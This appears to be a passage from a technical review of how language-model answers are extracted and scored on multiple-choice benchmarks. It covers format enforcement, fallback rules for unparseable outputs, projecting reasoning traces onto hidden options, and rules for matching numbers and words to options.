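Many of these changes are small for a test of 198 questions. Across all four formats in the study, only 7 of 48 GPQA comparisons for the six open-weight models (the first six in the table) were statistically significant, compared with 41 of 48 on competition mathematics. Asking for XML on GPQA therefore seems to do little harm to most models' scores, though Qwen3-32B may be an exception.

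Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy loss comes from requesting a format rather than enforcing it. Over three reasoning benchmarks, asking for a format lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Their XML results on GPQA show the opposite pattern, with the six open-weight models losing about 2 points on average when the researchers requested the format and 6.5 when they enforced it.

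Enforcing a format can also produce a well-formed reply with no answer in it. On mathematics problems with an enforced XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." inside the answer tag. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns of wrong answers in a valid format, especially from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. A small model may need to write out its intermediate steps, and a rigid format makes it fit them into fields meant for software.

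Verma came to the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues: that enforcement causes the loss and the request costs almost nothing. He tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each:

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Most of the evidence that enforcing a format greatly lowers scores comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points. The effect of requesting a format also depends on the task. When asked for JSON, Qwen3-8B gained 4.2 points in Verma's test but lost 9.1 in Lee and colleagues' test on harder mathematics problems. Neither study supports a general rule about whether requesting the format or enforcing it lowers scores.

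Some apparent format effects are measurement errors. In Verma's first run, he left Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode on and the token limit cut off its answers. Its free-form score was therefore only 27.2%, which looked like a large effect of format. Lee and colleagues found that their extraction rules missed correct mathematical answers inside markup, which made formats look more harmful than they were, so they switched to a language model as grader. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

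The most recent contribution, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, includes a proof that enforcement can't hurt under certain conditions. Suppose the model has already written its reasoning and now has to give a final answer. Let *p* be the probability that it writes the correct answer in the required form. Constrained decoding removes the forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the others, so this probability becomes

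*p* / *Z*,

where *Z* is the product, over the steps of the correct answer, of the share of probability that the permitted tokens held before rescaling. *Z* is at most 1, so the probability of a correct answer stays the same or rises. For example, if a model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.70, the three other letters 0.20 in total and all other tokens 0.10, then limiting it to the four letters raises the correct one to 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78.

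The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and that the reasoning is the same in both cases. If the format also constrains the reasoning, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues, enforcement can raise or lower scores. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong form as an error. An evaluator who accepts such answers, as Lee and colleagues did, would see less benefit from enforcement.

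In experiments on mathematics and letter puzzles, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from limits based on the task, such as requiring exactly four letters when the answer has four. They did not test multiple-choice questions, but limiting the last token to A, B, C or D is a similar constraint.

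Although their conclusions differ, both camps find that models do better when they reason freely first and format the answer afterwards. Lee and colleagues used a second call to format the answer, which gave significantly higher scores than a single formatted reply in 10 of 24 GPQA comparisons and 42 of 72 overall. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both steps in one pass by switching on the format constraint when the model is about to end its reply. Every output then had a valid format, and the method added only 5 to 20 tokens. Jo and colleagues' Answer Regeneration compares the letters' probabilities after the reasoning, which amounts to enforcing a one-letter answer at the end.

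If an evaluator forces every response to end with an answer letter, even unfinished reasoning traces get one and there are no parsing failures to count. The evaluator therefore needs to record separately which traces reached the token limit.

### What to do with an unreadable output

When an evaluator only asks for a format, some outputs will usually contain no readable letter, and the fallback rule determines how they count. With the tag prompt, Llama 3.1-8B answered 41 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, and 58 outputs did not parse. Three simple rules give these scores:

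| Fallback rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark as wrong | 41 / 198 | 20.7% |
| Draw a random letter | (41 + 58 × ¼) / 198 | 28.0% expected |
| Drop the question | 41 / (198 − 58) | 29.3% |

The published score is 20.7%, so Yan and colleagues marked the failures as wrong. Blind guessing would be expected to score 25%, but a guesser always gives a letter and Llama often didn't, so the lower score doesn't mean that Llama knows less than a guesser. If all 58 unread outputs had reached the right answer, the score would have been 50.0%.

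Marking failures as wrong is reasonable if the test is also meant to measure instruction following, since a user who needs a letter can't use an output without one. But it exaggerates differences in knowledge when some models fail much more often than others. Phi-4 led Llama by 37.4 points under this rule, whereas the expected gap would be 30.2 points if failures were given random letters.

The rule used for MMLU-Pro treats a missing answer as a guess and replaces it with a random letter. *ABCD* describes this as the standard fallback. The random draws add noise, and in the Llama example a single set of them would usually give a score between 25% and 31%. An evaluator can avoid the noise by adding the expected credit, a quarter of a point for each failure, instead of drawing letters. The rule also has less effect when questions have more options. With ten options per question, the expected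 score in the example would be 23.6%.

Dropping the failures assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it left unanswered. This is doubtful if long outputs cause the failures, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning. Dropping them also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. This does little harm when failures are very rare, as they were in the chatbot comparison by Wang, Baumann and colleagues, but in the Llama example it would remove more than a quarter of the test.

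The evaluator can also run the question again. If the program always picks the most likely token, an identical prompt will normally produce the same failure, so the retry needs a different prompt, some randomness or, if the output was cut off, a higher token limit. Retries give some questions more attempts than others, so the evaluator should decide in advance how many to allow and report how many outputs needed one.

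*ABCD* asks the model to write out the full text of its chosen option, and a program picks the option closest in meaning. If the patterns find no final answer, the program compares the last sentence of the output with the options instead. The researchers report that this was rarely necessary. This fallback can recover an answer that the model stated in an unexpected form, but if the output stopped mid-calculation, the last sentence may contain no answer, and the program will still pick the closest option.

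An evaluator who publishes the counts (here 41 correct, 99 wrong and 58 unparsed) lets readers work out the score under any of the three simple rules. But none of these rules can correct the score when most responses fail to parse. In the plain harness run, Phi-4 had 8 correct answers and 177 parsing failures. Its score is 4.0% if failures count as wrong, an expected 26.4% if they are replaced with random letters, and 38.1% if they are dropped, all far below the 58.1% it scored with its chat template. With so many failures, the evaluator needs to fix the prompt and run the test again.

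## How does a second model map a reasoning trace onto options the first never saw?

The methods described so far are mostly forms of extraction. For projection, Yan and colleagues built a procedure that withholds the options until the reasoning is finished. They call it cascaded information disclosure, and they want it to measure how well a model solves a problem rather than how well it picks from a list. In the notation used earlier, the tested model *f* receives only the question *q* and writes a trace

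*t* = *f*(*q*).

A projector *P* then receives the trace and the set of options *C*, but not the question, and returns an option, *P*(*t*, *C*).

### Stage one: reasoning without the options

Yan and colleagues tell the tested model that it can't see the options, and that a second AI, which can, will rely on its analysis to choose one. They found that models behaved more stably when the prompt explained this arrangement. The prompt then gives three instructions:

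- Don't refuse, add disclaimers or object that the task is impossible without the options.
- Reason rigorously from scientific concepts, principles and equations, and work out the most plausible answer or the exact properties that the right answer must have.
- Don't quote, paraphrase or repeat the question.

The model puts its reasoning in one pair of XML tags and a short final answer in another. It can use up to 8,192 tokens.

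The ban on repeating the question is meant to keep the question from reaching the projector. It can only partly succeed, because an answer usually reveals the question even without the original wording. For example, one trace that Phi-4 wrote for an ARC-Challenge question begins "To determine which component is not part of an atom", which is the question in slightly different words.

### Stage two: the projector's instructions

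The projector's prompt is longer and stricter. The table paraphrases its instructions and gives the likely purpose of each.

| Instruction to the projector | Problem it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Your only goal is to select the best option on the basis of the trace. | The projector grades or improves the reasoning. |
| Don't solve the question again. Judge the options only by how well they fit the trace's conclusions. | The tested model gets credit for the projector's knowledge. |
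| Don't refuse, express uncertainty or report that nothing fits. Pick the closest option, however imperfect. | The output contains no letter. |
| Put numbers into scientific notation and the same units before comparing them. | A change of unit looks like a different answer. |
| Compare the main ideas, equations and qualitative statements. | A correct answer in other words goes unrecognised. |
| If options tie, take the first in alphabetical order and explain the tie. | The choice between them is arbitrary. |
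| Summarise the trace's conclusion in one sentence, assess every option, then justify the choice. | The projector picks a letter before it has compared the options. |
| End with one capital letter in the answer tag. Never leave the tag blank, put words in it or write outside the required tags. | The program can't read the answer. |

Yan and colleagues explain only the ban on solving the question, which they included so that the score would reflect the quality of the trace. The other purposes are inferences from the wording.

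The formatting instructions left no parsing failures on GPQA and almost none on ARC-Challenge. With Phi-4 as the projector, parsing failed on one ARC-Challenge question in 1,172 (0.09%) for Llama's traces and on none for the other models' traces. The researchers attribute such failures to the projector refusing to choose.

The ban on solving can keep the projector from ruling out a wrong option, as one of the paper's examples shows. Qwen 2.5-7B derived a formula for the effect of noise on a quantum system, but none of the options matched it exactly. Phi-4, as the projector, chose the option that looked most similar. The formula is a sum of terms whose weights must add up to 1. In the chosen option they add up to 1 − *p*/4, where *p* is the strength of the noise, so that option can't be right. A projector that worked through the problem might have rejected it, but Phi-4's instructions were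 only to compare the options with the trace.

### Which model should do the projecting?

Yan and colleagues tried three kinds of model as projector: the tested model itself, Phi-4 for every model's traces, and GPT-4o for every model's traces. The scores on GPQA Diamond, in percent, were:

| Model that wrote the traces | Projected by itself | Projected by Phi-4 | Projected by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
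| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.8 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 31.3 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 30.3 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 40.4 | 41.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 42.4 | 44.9 | 46.5 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 51.5 | 51.5 | 47.5 |

The other five models all scored higher when Phi-4 projected their traces than when they did it themselves, though some of the gains were only one or two questions. The effect was clearer on ARC-Challenge, which has more questions. Llama's score there rose from 80.4% to 87.7%, and Gemma's from 84.6% to 90.1%. As with Answer Regeneration, the scores alone don't show whether the second model reads the traces better or repairs some of their mistakes.

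A stronger projector does not always give higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, replacing Phi-4 with GPT-4o raised four of the scores but lowered two by 4 points each, including the score for Phi-4's own traces. The results show no consistent sign that Phi-4 is biased toward its own traces, because on GPQA Main those traces scored 1.8 points lower with Phi-4 than with GPT-4o.

Yan and colleagues also had each of the six open-weight models project the same traces onto the options, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They compared this with a simpler use of a second model, in which a judge reads the trace and the keyed answer and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

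| Benchmark | Gap between projectors, in points | Gap between judges, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 to 7.6 | 8.2 to 31.9 |
| GPQA Main | 2.2 to 5.8 | 9.6 to 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | about 4 to 10 | about 12 to 24 |

Each range covers the six models that wrote the traces. Projection depended much less than judging on the choice of second model, perhaps because judges can vary in how strictly they treat flawed reasoning, while a projector only has to find the nearest option. Agreement between projectors doesn't prove that they are right, since they could all assign a wrong trace to the keyed answer. The 7-point gap on ARC-Challenge is still larger than the difference between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

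If each model projects its own traces onto the options, its score depends partly on its matching skill. Using one shared projector removes that difference, but the projector may still interpret some models' writing more accurately than others', so the recovery rate and false-credit rate in the accounting identity can still differ between models.

### A word-overlap rule in place of a model

Projection doesn't require a language model. Yan and colleagues also tried a rule based on BLEU, a measure developed to compare machine translations with human ones. BLEU calculates the shares of one text's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also occur in another text. It combines these shares into a single score, with a penalty for texts that are too short. The rule scores each option against the stage-one response and picks the option with the highest score.

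The method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it compares words rather than meanings. If a trace for the water-heating question ended with "126,000 joules", it would share no words with the option "126 kJ". A trace that concludes that a reaction does not release heat may share most of its words with an option that means the opposite.

On GPQA Diamond, the rule compared with Phi-4 as follows:

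| Model that wrote the traces | Score with Phi-4 | Score with the BLEU rule | Traces for which the rule gave no option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32.83% | 20.71% | 38.89% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 31.82% | 32.83% | 2.02% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 34.85% | 28.79% | 13.13% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 41.92% | 35.35% | 2.02% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 44.95% | 33.33% | 0.51% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 51.52% | 34.34% | 1.52% |

Phi-4's traces had the largest difference, 17 points. The rule failed to return an option for only three of them, so nearly all of the loss must come from wrong matches. Llama's 12-point difference has another cause, since the rule returned nothing for 77 of its 198 traces, presumably because they lacked the required tags. Picking a random letter for each of those would have raised the expected score to 30.4%, close to the 32.83% with Phi-4.

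For Gemma's traces, the rule scored two questions higher than the language model. This is weak evidence that the rule extracts Gemma's answers accurately. If few of those traces are correct, even perfect extraction would recover few correct answers, and the score depends largely on how often wrong traces are matched to the keyed answer by chance.

The rule's most serious weakness is that it hardly distinguishes between models. Phi-4's traces beat Gemma's by 19.7 points when a language model mapped them onto the options, but by only 1.5 points under the rule. The accounting identity predicts that the gap will shrink like this when a procedure credits wrong traces almost as often as correct ones.

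### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions don't make sense without their options. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" has several correct answers until the list narrows them to one. If a model names neon when argon is the only noble gas listed, its answer is correct, but the second model has no option to match it to.

The ARC-Challenge question "Which of these is not part of an atom?" has this fault. Its options were isotope, proton, nucleus and electron. Given the options, Phi-4 chose isotope, the keyed answer. Without them, it concluded that a molecule, ion, nucleus, quark or photon is not part of an atom, and the projector picked nucleus. Yan and colleagues present this as a real error that the options had hidden, and Phi-4 was wrong about the nucleus. But "a molecule" would have been a good answer to the question as Phi-4 received it, and it would still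 have matched none of the options.

To see how much this matters, Yan and colleagues rewrote the GPQA Diamond questions by hand so that each could stand alone. They then repeated the procedure with Phi-4 as the projector. Scores changed by these amounts:

| Model that wrote the traces | Change in points | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-9B | +3.5 | +7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +3.5 | +7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0 |
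| Qwen 2.5-32B | −1.0 | −2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −2.0 | −4 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | −5.6 | −11 |

The average change is close to zero, and the researchers conclude that evaluators can use existing questions without rewriting them. That seems reasonable for GPQA Diamond's average score, but the test is less informative about the questions that depend on their options. Yan and colleagues don't report how many questions needed rewriting, and if there were only a few, even a large effect on those would barely change the average. New wording also leads to new traces, which will change some answers by chance.

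Other benchmarks may contain many more such questions. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) removed MMLU-Pro questions that seemed unsuitable for free-text answers. They dropped questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", and questions that did not end in a full stop or question mark, since many of those are unfinished sentences that the options complete. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions.

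The researchers acknowledge that the filter probably removed some usable questions. It can also miss unusable ones. Their printed list of phrases does not include "which of these", so the atom question would pass. Other questions are clear without options but call for an answer in a particular form. One legal question asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law, and each option combines a choice with a reason. A model could choose the right law for a reason that appears in no option. Raman and colleagues therefore advise question writers to avoid referring to the options, and either to define a standard free-text answer or to match answers to options afterwards.

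### Other two-step methods

Evaluators were already using a second model call to extract answers before they began hiding the options from the first. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) first had a model reason after the words "Let's think step by step". They then sent the question and the reasoning back to the same model with an ending such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and took the first capital letter of the reply as the answer. The ending affected the score. On a test of reasoning about dates, a version of GPT-3 scored 67.5% with an ending suited to the answer format and 61.8% with a plain "The answer is".

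*MMBench* (2023), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, uses a second model to match replies to options. A program first searches the tested model's reply for an option letter. If it finds none, ChatGPT receives the question, the options and the reply, and picks the option that fits, or returns "Z" if the reply differs greatly from all of them. *AVTrustBench* (2025) applies the same two steps to models that process sound and video, with GPT-4 as the matcher, and also sends GPT-4 any reply that names several options. In both benchmarks, the tested model is given the options from the start. The matcher also receives the question, so it could work out its own answer, as in Answer Regeneration.

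Economics benchmarks then moved the options to the second step. In Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), *STEER*, a format called "separate" used two calls, but the model already saw the options in the first. The version that withholds them, called "hidden", appears in Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025), *STEER-ME*. (*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* credits it to the 2024 paper, whose own description does not match.)

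*STEER-ME* gives an example in which GPT-4o had to calculate the total demand for bedding from 820 urban and 384 suburban shoppers. With the options in view, it multiplied each group's demand per person by the number of people and reached the keyed answer of about 5,412. With the options hidden, it left out the multiplication and got 7.944. It was then shown the options and asked for a single letter, and it picked 1,832.01, the smallest option and so the closest to its own answer. On questions about maximising profit, hiding the options lowered GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 27.1%.

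Unlike in Yan and colleagues' procedure, in the hidden format the same model always does the matching and still has the question in its context. An ordinary model must reply with a single letter, so it has no room to reason about the options. But models trained to reason before every answer can't skip that step, so they may solve the problem again once the options appear, as Raman and colleagues point out in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*.

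Answering with a single letter also loses some correct answers. The same paper reports how often models reached the correct free answer and then chose a wrong letter, from 0.78% for Llama-3-8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The paper doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, so they are hard to compare with other error rates. In one analysis, the researchers allowed for such losses by counting a question as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right.

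*IntrAgent* (Ma, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 315 questions about scientific papers, each with six options that the tested systems never see. The systems write short answers, and GPT-4.1 matches each answer to an option. The researchers rejected BLEU because scientists use many names for the same thing, such as "AgNP" and "silver nanoparticle". If GPT-4.1 can't confidently match an answer, it chooses "None of the above", which is the correct answer to some questions.

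Ma and colleagues compared three matching models with human experts on 65 physics questions, using answers from two systems. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about whether an answer was correct in 65 cases for one system and 61 for the other. GPT-4o agreed in 59 and 60, and DeepSeek-R1 in 61 and 61. Despite this high agreement, the choice of matching model changed which system came first. The table shows the scores of their own system, IntrAgent, when it ran on each of three language models:

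| Model that wrote the answers | Matched by GPT-4o | Matched by GPT-4.1 | Matched by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 75.4% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.9% | 78.5% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 72.3% | 76.9% |

DeepSeek-R1's answers ranked last when GPT-4.1 matched them to the options and first when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching. Each question is worth 1.5 points, so the shifts between those two columns represent only three to five questions, too few to establish that DeepSeek-R1 favours its own answers. An evaluator could reduce the risk of such bias by using a matching model that is not being compared.

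## Which option is closest to a number?

When the options are numbers and the model's number isn't one of them, different measures of closeness can lead to different letters.

The problem can arise whenever a model calculates an answer before it picks a letter. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had language models write programs and let an interpreter do the calculations. The interpreter returns a number, so a multiple-choice test needs another step to convert it to a letter. Models sometimes have to do this matching themselves, even when they see the options from the start. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to choose the closest option if none is precisely correct, but the prompt doesn't define "closest".

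### Three measures of distance

Suppose that a trace ends with a positive number *x*, and the projector compares it with each option *o*. It could use any of these rules:

- Absolute difference: pick the option with the smallest |*x* − *o*|.
- Difference of logarithms: pick the option with the smallest |log₁₀ *x* − log₁₀ *o*|. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so 2 is as far from 1 as 200 is from 100.
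- Exponent first: write each number in scientific notation, as a coefficient *m* (at least 1 and below 10) times 10 to the power of an exponent *e*. Pick the option with the smallest |*e*ₓ − *e*ₒ|. If several options share that exponent gap, pick the one among them with the smallest |*m*ₓ − *m*ₒ|.

The projector prompt by Yan and colleagues asks for the same units and scientific notation, and then for the "smallest numerical difference (consider both coefficient and exponent)". That wording fits all three rules. "Numerical difference" suggests the absolute difference, while the mention of the exponent suggests one of the other two. Here is how the rules treat two invented cases:

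| Number in the trace | Options | Absolute difference | Difference of logarithms | Exponent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 9.6 × 10³ | 9.0 × 10³ and 1.0 × 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁴ | 9.0 × 10³ |

In the first case, the smaller option is closer to the trace's number by difference (3 × 10⁻⁵ versus 6 × 10⁻⁵). The larger option is closer by ratio, because it is 2.5 times the trace's number (a logarithmic distance of 0.40), while the trace's number is four times the smaller option (a distance of 0.60). In the second case, 9,600 is closer to 10,000 by both difference and ratio, but the exponent-first rule picks 9,000 because 9,600 and 9,000 both have exponent 3, while 10,000 has exponent 4.

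Between two neighbouring options *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller, the absolute rule switches from *a* to *b* at (*a* + *b*)/2. The logarithmic rule switches at √(*ab*), which is always lower, so for numbers between those points it picks *b* while the absolute rule picks *a*. For 9,000 and 10,000, the switching points are 9,500 and about 9,487, so the rules hardly ever give different answers. They give different answers across 26% of the gap between the options when *b* is ten times *a*, and across 47% when *b* is 1,000 times *a*. The choice of rule therefore matters most when the options differ by powers of ten.

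The option with the smallest percentage error depends on what the percentage is taken of. Dividing the difference by the trace's number always picks the same option as the absolute difference. If the difference is divided by the option instead, the rule favours large options even more than logarithms do. For example, a trace value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is 100% above an option of 10⁻⁵ and 80% below an option of 10⁻⁴, so this rule would pick 10⁻⁴, which is five times the model's own answer.

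The best rule depends on the mistakes that models make. A forgotten factor of two or a misplaced decimal point changes the result by a fixed factor, so the logarithmic distance is the same whatever the size of the number. Comparing exponents first is the hardest rule to defend, because it puts 9,999 and 10,000 in different classes. A language model used as the projector may also switch rules, comparing differences on one question and powers of ten on the next, so an evaluator who wants a known rule should calculate the distances in code.

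### Units, signs and several numbers

Everything must be converted to the same units, but the result can still depend on which units the projector uses. Suppose the 9,600 in the second case is in joules. In calories, the trace's number is about 2,294 and the options are about 2,151 and 2,390. All three have the exponent 3, so the exponent-first rule compares coefficients and picks the larger option, whereas in joules it picks the smaller one. The other two rules pick the same option in both units.

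The absolute rule has a similar weakness with logarithmic scales. If the numbers in the first case are hydrogen ion concentrations in moles per litre, a chemist could also express them as pH. The trace's number becomes pH 4.4 and the options become pH 5 and pH 4. The closer option by absolute difference is now pH 4, which is the concentration of 10⁻⁴ that was farther away before the conversion.

A number without a unit can cause larger errors, especially if the projector isn't given the question. In the water-heating example, the keyed answer was 126 kJ, so a trace that ends with "126,000" is correct if the number is in joules. A projector that treats the number as kilojoules would pick the largest option, 252 kJ.

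Negative numbers need a separate rule because they have no real logarithm. Suppose a model calculates a heat change of −286 kJ and the options include +286 and +30. By absolute difference, +30 is closer. A projector that ignores signs would pick +286, and would give credit for a sign error if +286 is the correct answer.

Many traces contain several numbers. A model might finish the water problem with "126 kJ (about 30 kcal)". For questions with numerical answers and no options, *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) takes the last integer on the last line and requires it to equal the correct one. That rule would return 30 here. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) takes the last answer in a mathematical box, allows for percentages and angle units, and rejects ambiguous multiple answers on problems that call for an integer. Even with a box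 or tag, the projector needs a rule for a range such as "100 to 130 kJ", or for options that each contain two quantities.

### Rules that require a match

An evaluator can avoid measuring distance by accepting only numbers that match an option after rounding. Ma and colleagues do this in their benchmark of questions about scientific papers. If the answer and the option have the same number of decimal places, GPT-4.1 must compare them directly. If not, it rounds the longer one to the length of the shorter. An answer of 1.1111 therefore matches an option of 1.1, but 2.01 does not match 1.98.

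Raman and colleagues describe a test for answers given without options. They round the correct answer to the number of significant figures in the model's answer, and mark the model correct if the two are equal. This penalises a model for giving more digits than it got right.

A tolerance is more lenient. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, accept any result within 5% of the correct value. The table applies these rules to four invented answers when the key is 1.98 and the other options are 1.50 and 2.50:

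| Model's answer | Closest option | Within 5% | Decimal places | Significant figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | credit | credit | credit | credit |
| 1.977 | credit | credit | credit | no credit |
| 2.01 | credit | credit | no credit | no credit |
| 2.20 | credit | no credit | no credit | no credit |

Both rounding rules accept 2.0 and reject 2.01, although the two answers are almost equally close to the key, so a model can gain credit by giving fewer digits. Decimal places are also a poor measure of precision. Under Ma and colleagues' rule, 1,234.5 doesn't match 1,234.6, but 0.14 matches 0.1.

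Strict rules can also give false credit. GPT-4.1 picks "None of the above" when nothing matches, and that is the keyed answer to nine of Ma and colleagues' 65 physics questions because the paper doesn't contain the information. If one of those nine questions asks for a number, a made-up figure that matches no option counts as correct.

Raman and colleagues describe a test that compares significant figures, but the code they printed counts digits after the decimal point. If the correct answer is 5,412.3 and the model gives 5,400, the described test would accept the model's answer as correct to two significant figures, but the code rejects it. The code even rejects 0.00004 when that is the correct answer. Python writes that number as 4e-05, which has no decimal point, so the code rounds the correct answer to zero before comparing. The researchers first ran their grader over the correct answers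 and kept only the questions it could handle, which may have removed such cases.

### How a wrong number earns credit

Under either the absolute or the logarithmic rule, each option owns an interval of values. For the water-heating question, the intervals in kilojoules are:

| Option | Absolute difference | Difference of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| A) 42 | below 84 | below 72.7 |
| B) 126 (keyed) | 84 to 147 | 72.7 to 145.5 |
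| C) 168 | 147 to 210 | 145.5 to 205.8 |
| D) 252 | above 210 | above 205.8 |

Any wrong number in the keyed option's interval counts as correct. Under the absolute rule, a model can be 33% too low or 16% too high and still get full credit. If *L* and *U* are the ends of the keyed interval, the false-credit rate for numerical answers is

*g* = Pr(*L* < *x* < *U*, given that *x* is wrong).

The lowest option is the closest one to every number below it, and the highest is the closest to every number above it, so the size of an error may not matter if one of them is the key. Suppose the question asked about a full kilogram of water and the options stayed the same. The key would then be D, 252 kJ. A model that used the final temperature in kelvin instead of the temperature rise would calculate 1 × 4.2 × 353, or about 1,480 kJ. That is nearly six times the correct answer, but D is still the closest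 option, so the trace would get full credit. In the original half-kilogram question, the same mistake gives about 740 kJ, which is also closest to D but gets no credit because the key is B.

The intervals depend on the options' values, so the key's rank by size matters and shuffling the letters doesn't help. If every rank were equally likely, the key would be the lowest or highest value on half of all four-option questions and a fifth of ten-option questions. These cases would be rarer if test writers usually put wrong values on both sides of the key.

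The choice of wrong options also affects which numbers are matched to the correct one. Ma and colleagues based some of their wrong options on values that closely resemble the correct answer, which narrows the range of numbers closest to it. Raman and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks whose wrong options came from the incorrect answers of 60 open-source models. A common mistake then has its own option and is less likely to be matched to the correct one.

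Under the exponent-first rule, the numbers matched to a single option can fall in several separate intervals. For example, a tenfold error on the original water question gives 1,260 kJ. Its exponent, 3, is equally far from the exponents of 126, 168 and 252, so the rule compares coefficients, and 1.26 matches the key's coefficient exactly. The other two rules would match this answer to D.

### Evidence from calculation questions

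Ran and colleagues tested models on the same 670 atmospheric science problems in two ways. In one, the model saw four options and picked a letter. In the other, it had to write a program that calculated the answer without seeing the options. (For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, the scores with options come from an earlier benchmark paper.)

| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Calculated, within 5% | Calculated, within 20% |
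|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% |

The correction turns a score *p* into (*p* − ¼)/(1 − ¼), so that blind guessing scores zero. Even with this correction and the 20% tolerance, the models scored 20 to 39 points higher with options. Removing the problems that had wrong answer keys left a gap of 12 to 27 points.

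Few of the failures were near misses, since widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% added only 1.9 to 3.4 points. If a projector matched each failed result to the closest option, most of the false credit would probably go to numbers that were far off.

Ran and colleagues found that models often did this matching themselves. On problems where the calculated answer was far off, the same model with options often reached the same wrong value and then picked the nearest option. In the clearest cases, it wrote that its value was not on the list. On problems with several parts, a model could also earn credit for choosing the right letter when its program got one of the quantities wrong. But closest-value matching can't explain the whole gap, because options also let a model eliminate answers or work backwards. Writing a program may also have been an obstacle for the weakest models.

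Raman and colleagues tried to count how often models pick the nearest option. They took questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them, and checked whether the correct option was the one closest to the model's wrong answer. It was about 23% of the time for reasoning models. Across all the models they list, the share ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5-14B to 86% for Gemma-3-12b. If a wrong answer were equally likely to be closest to any of four options, it would be closest to the correct one about a quarter of the time. The 23% is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models choose by closeness, while Gemma's 86% is hard to explain by chance.

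No study appears to have measured how much changing only the distance rule affects scores on a science benchmark. The effect is limited because the rule matters only when the options are numbers, the number in the trace matches none of them, and different rules would select different options.

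## How is an answer in words matched to an option, and does the matching model solve the question itself?

An evaluator can calculate the distance between two numbers, but an answer in words may share no words with the option that means the same thing. If a trace ends with "the reaction gives off heat" and the option is "exothermic", the matcher, whether a rule or a model, has to connect the two. A language model can do this because it has learned some chemistry, but it may also be able to answer the question itself, and could then choose the keyed answer even when the trace doesn't support it.

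### Matching by spelling

The simplest matcher searches the output for the exact text of each option. A more lenient one uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. This tolerates typing errors, since "exotermic" is one edit from "exothermic" and three from "endothermic". But "exothermic" and "endothermic", which have opposite meanings, are only two edits apart. Neither method handles negation, since a search of "not endothermic" finds "endothermic".

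Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* that a simple word-matching rule can beat a trained model. The rule splits each option, including its label, into words and looks for them in the reply. An option scores 1 if all its words occur and a fraction if only some do. The highest-scoring option is chosen, but if there is a tie or no words match, the reply counts as having no valid answer.

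One ARC question in the study asks which structures carry a signal from the brain to an arm muscle, with options that include "A. sensory neurons" and "C. motor neurons". If a model replied "Motor neurons carry a signal to the muscle", option C would score two-thirds, for "motor" and "neurons". Option A would also score two-thirds, for "neurons" and the article "a", which matches its label. The rule would then return no valid answer, unless its clean-up step had removed the article.

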